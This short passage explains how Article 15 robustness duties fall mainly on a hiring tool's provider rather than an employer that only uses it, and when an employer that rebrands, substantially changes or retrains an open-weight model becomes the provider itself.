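Most of the Article 15 work falls on the system's provider, the company that develops it or sells it under its own name. An employer that only uses a hiring tool has lighter duties, such as following the instructions, assigning people to oversee the system and monitoring how it works. If the employer puts its own name on the tool or changes it substantially, it can legally become the provider and take on the robustness duties. A company that plans to retrain an open-weight model for hiring should find out whether it would become the provider before it starts, because it may have no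 supplier to share the work with.
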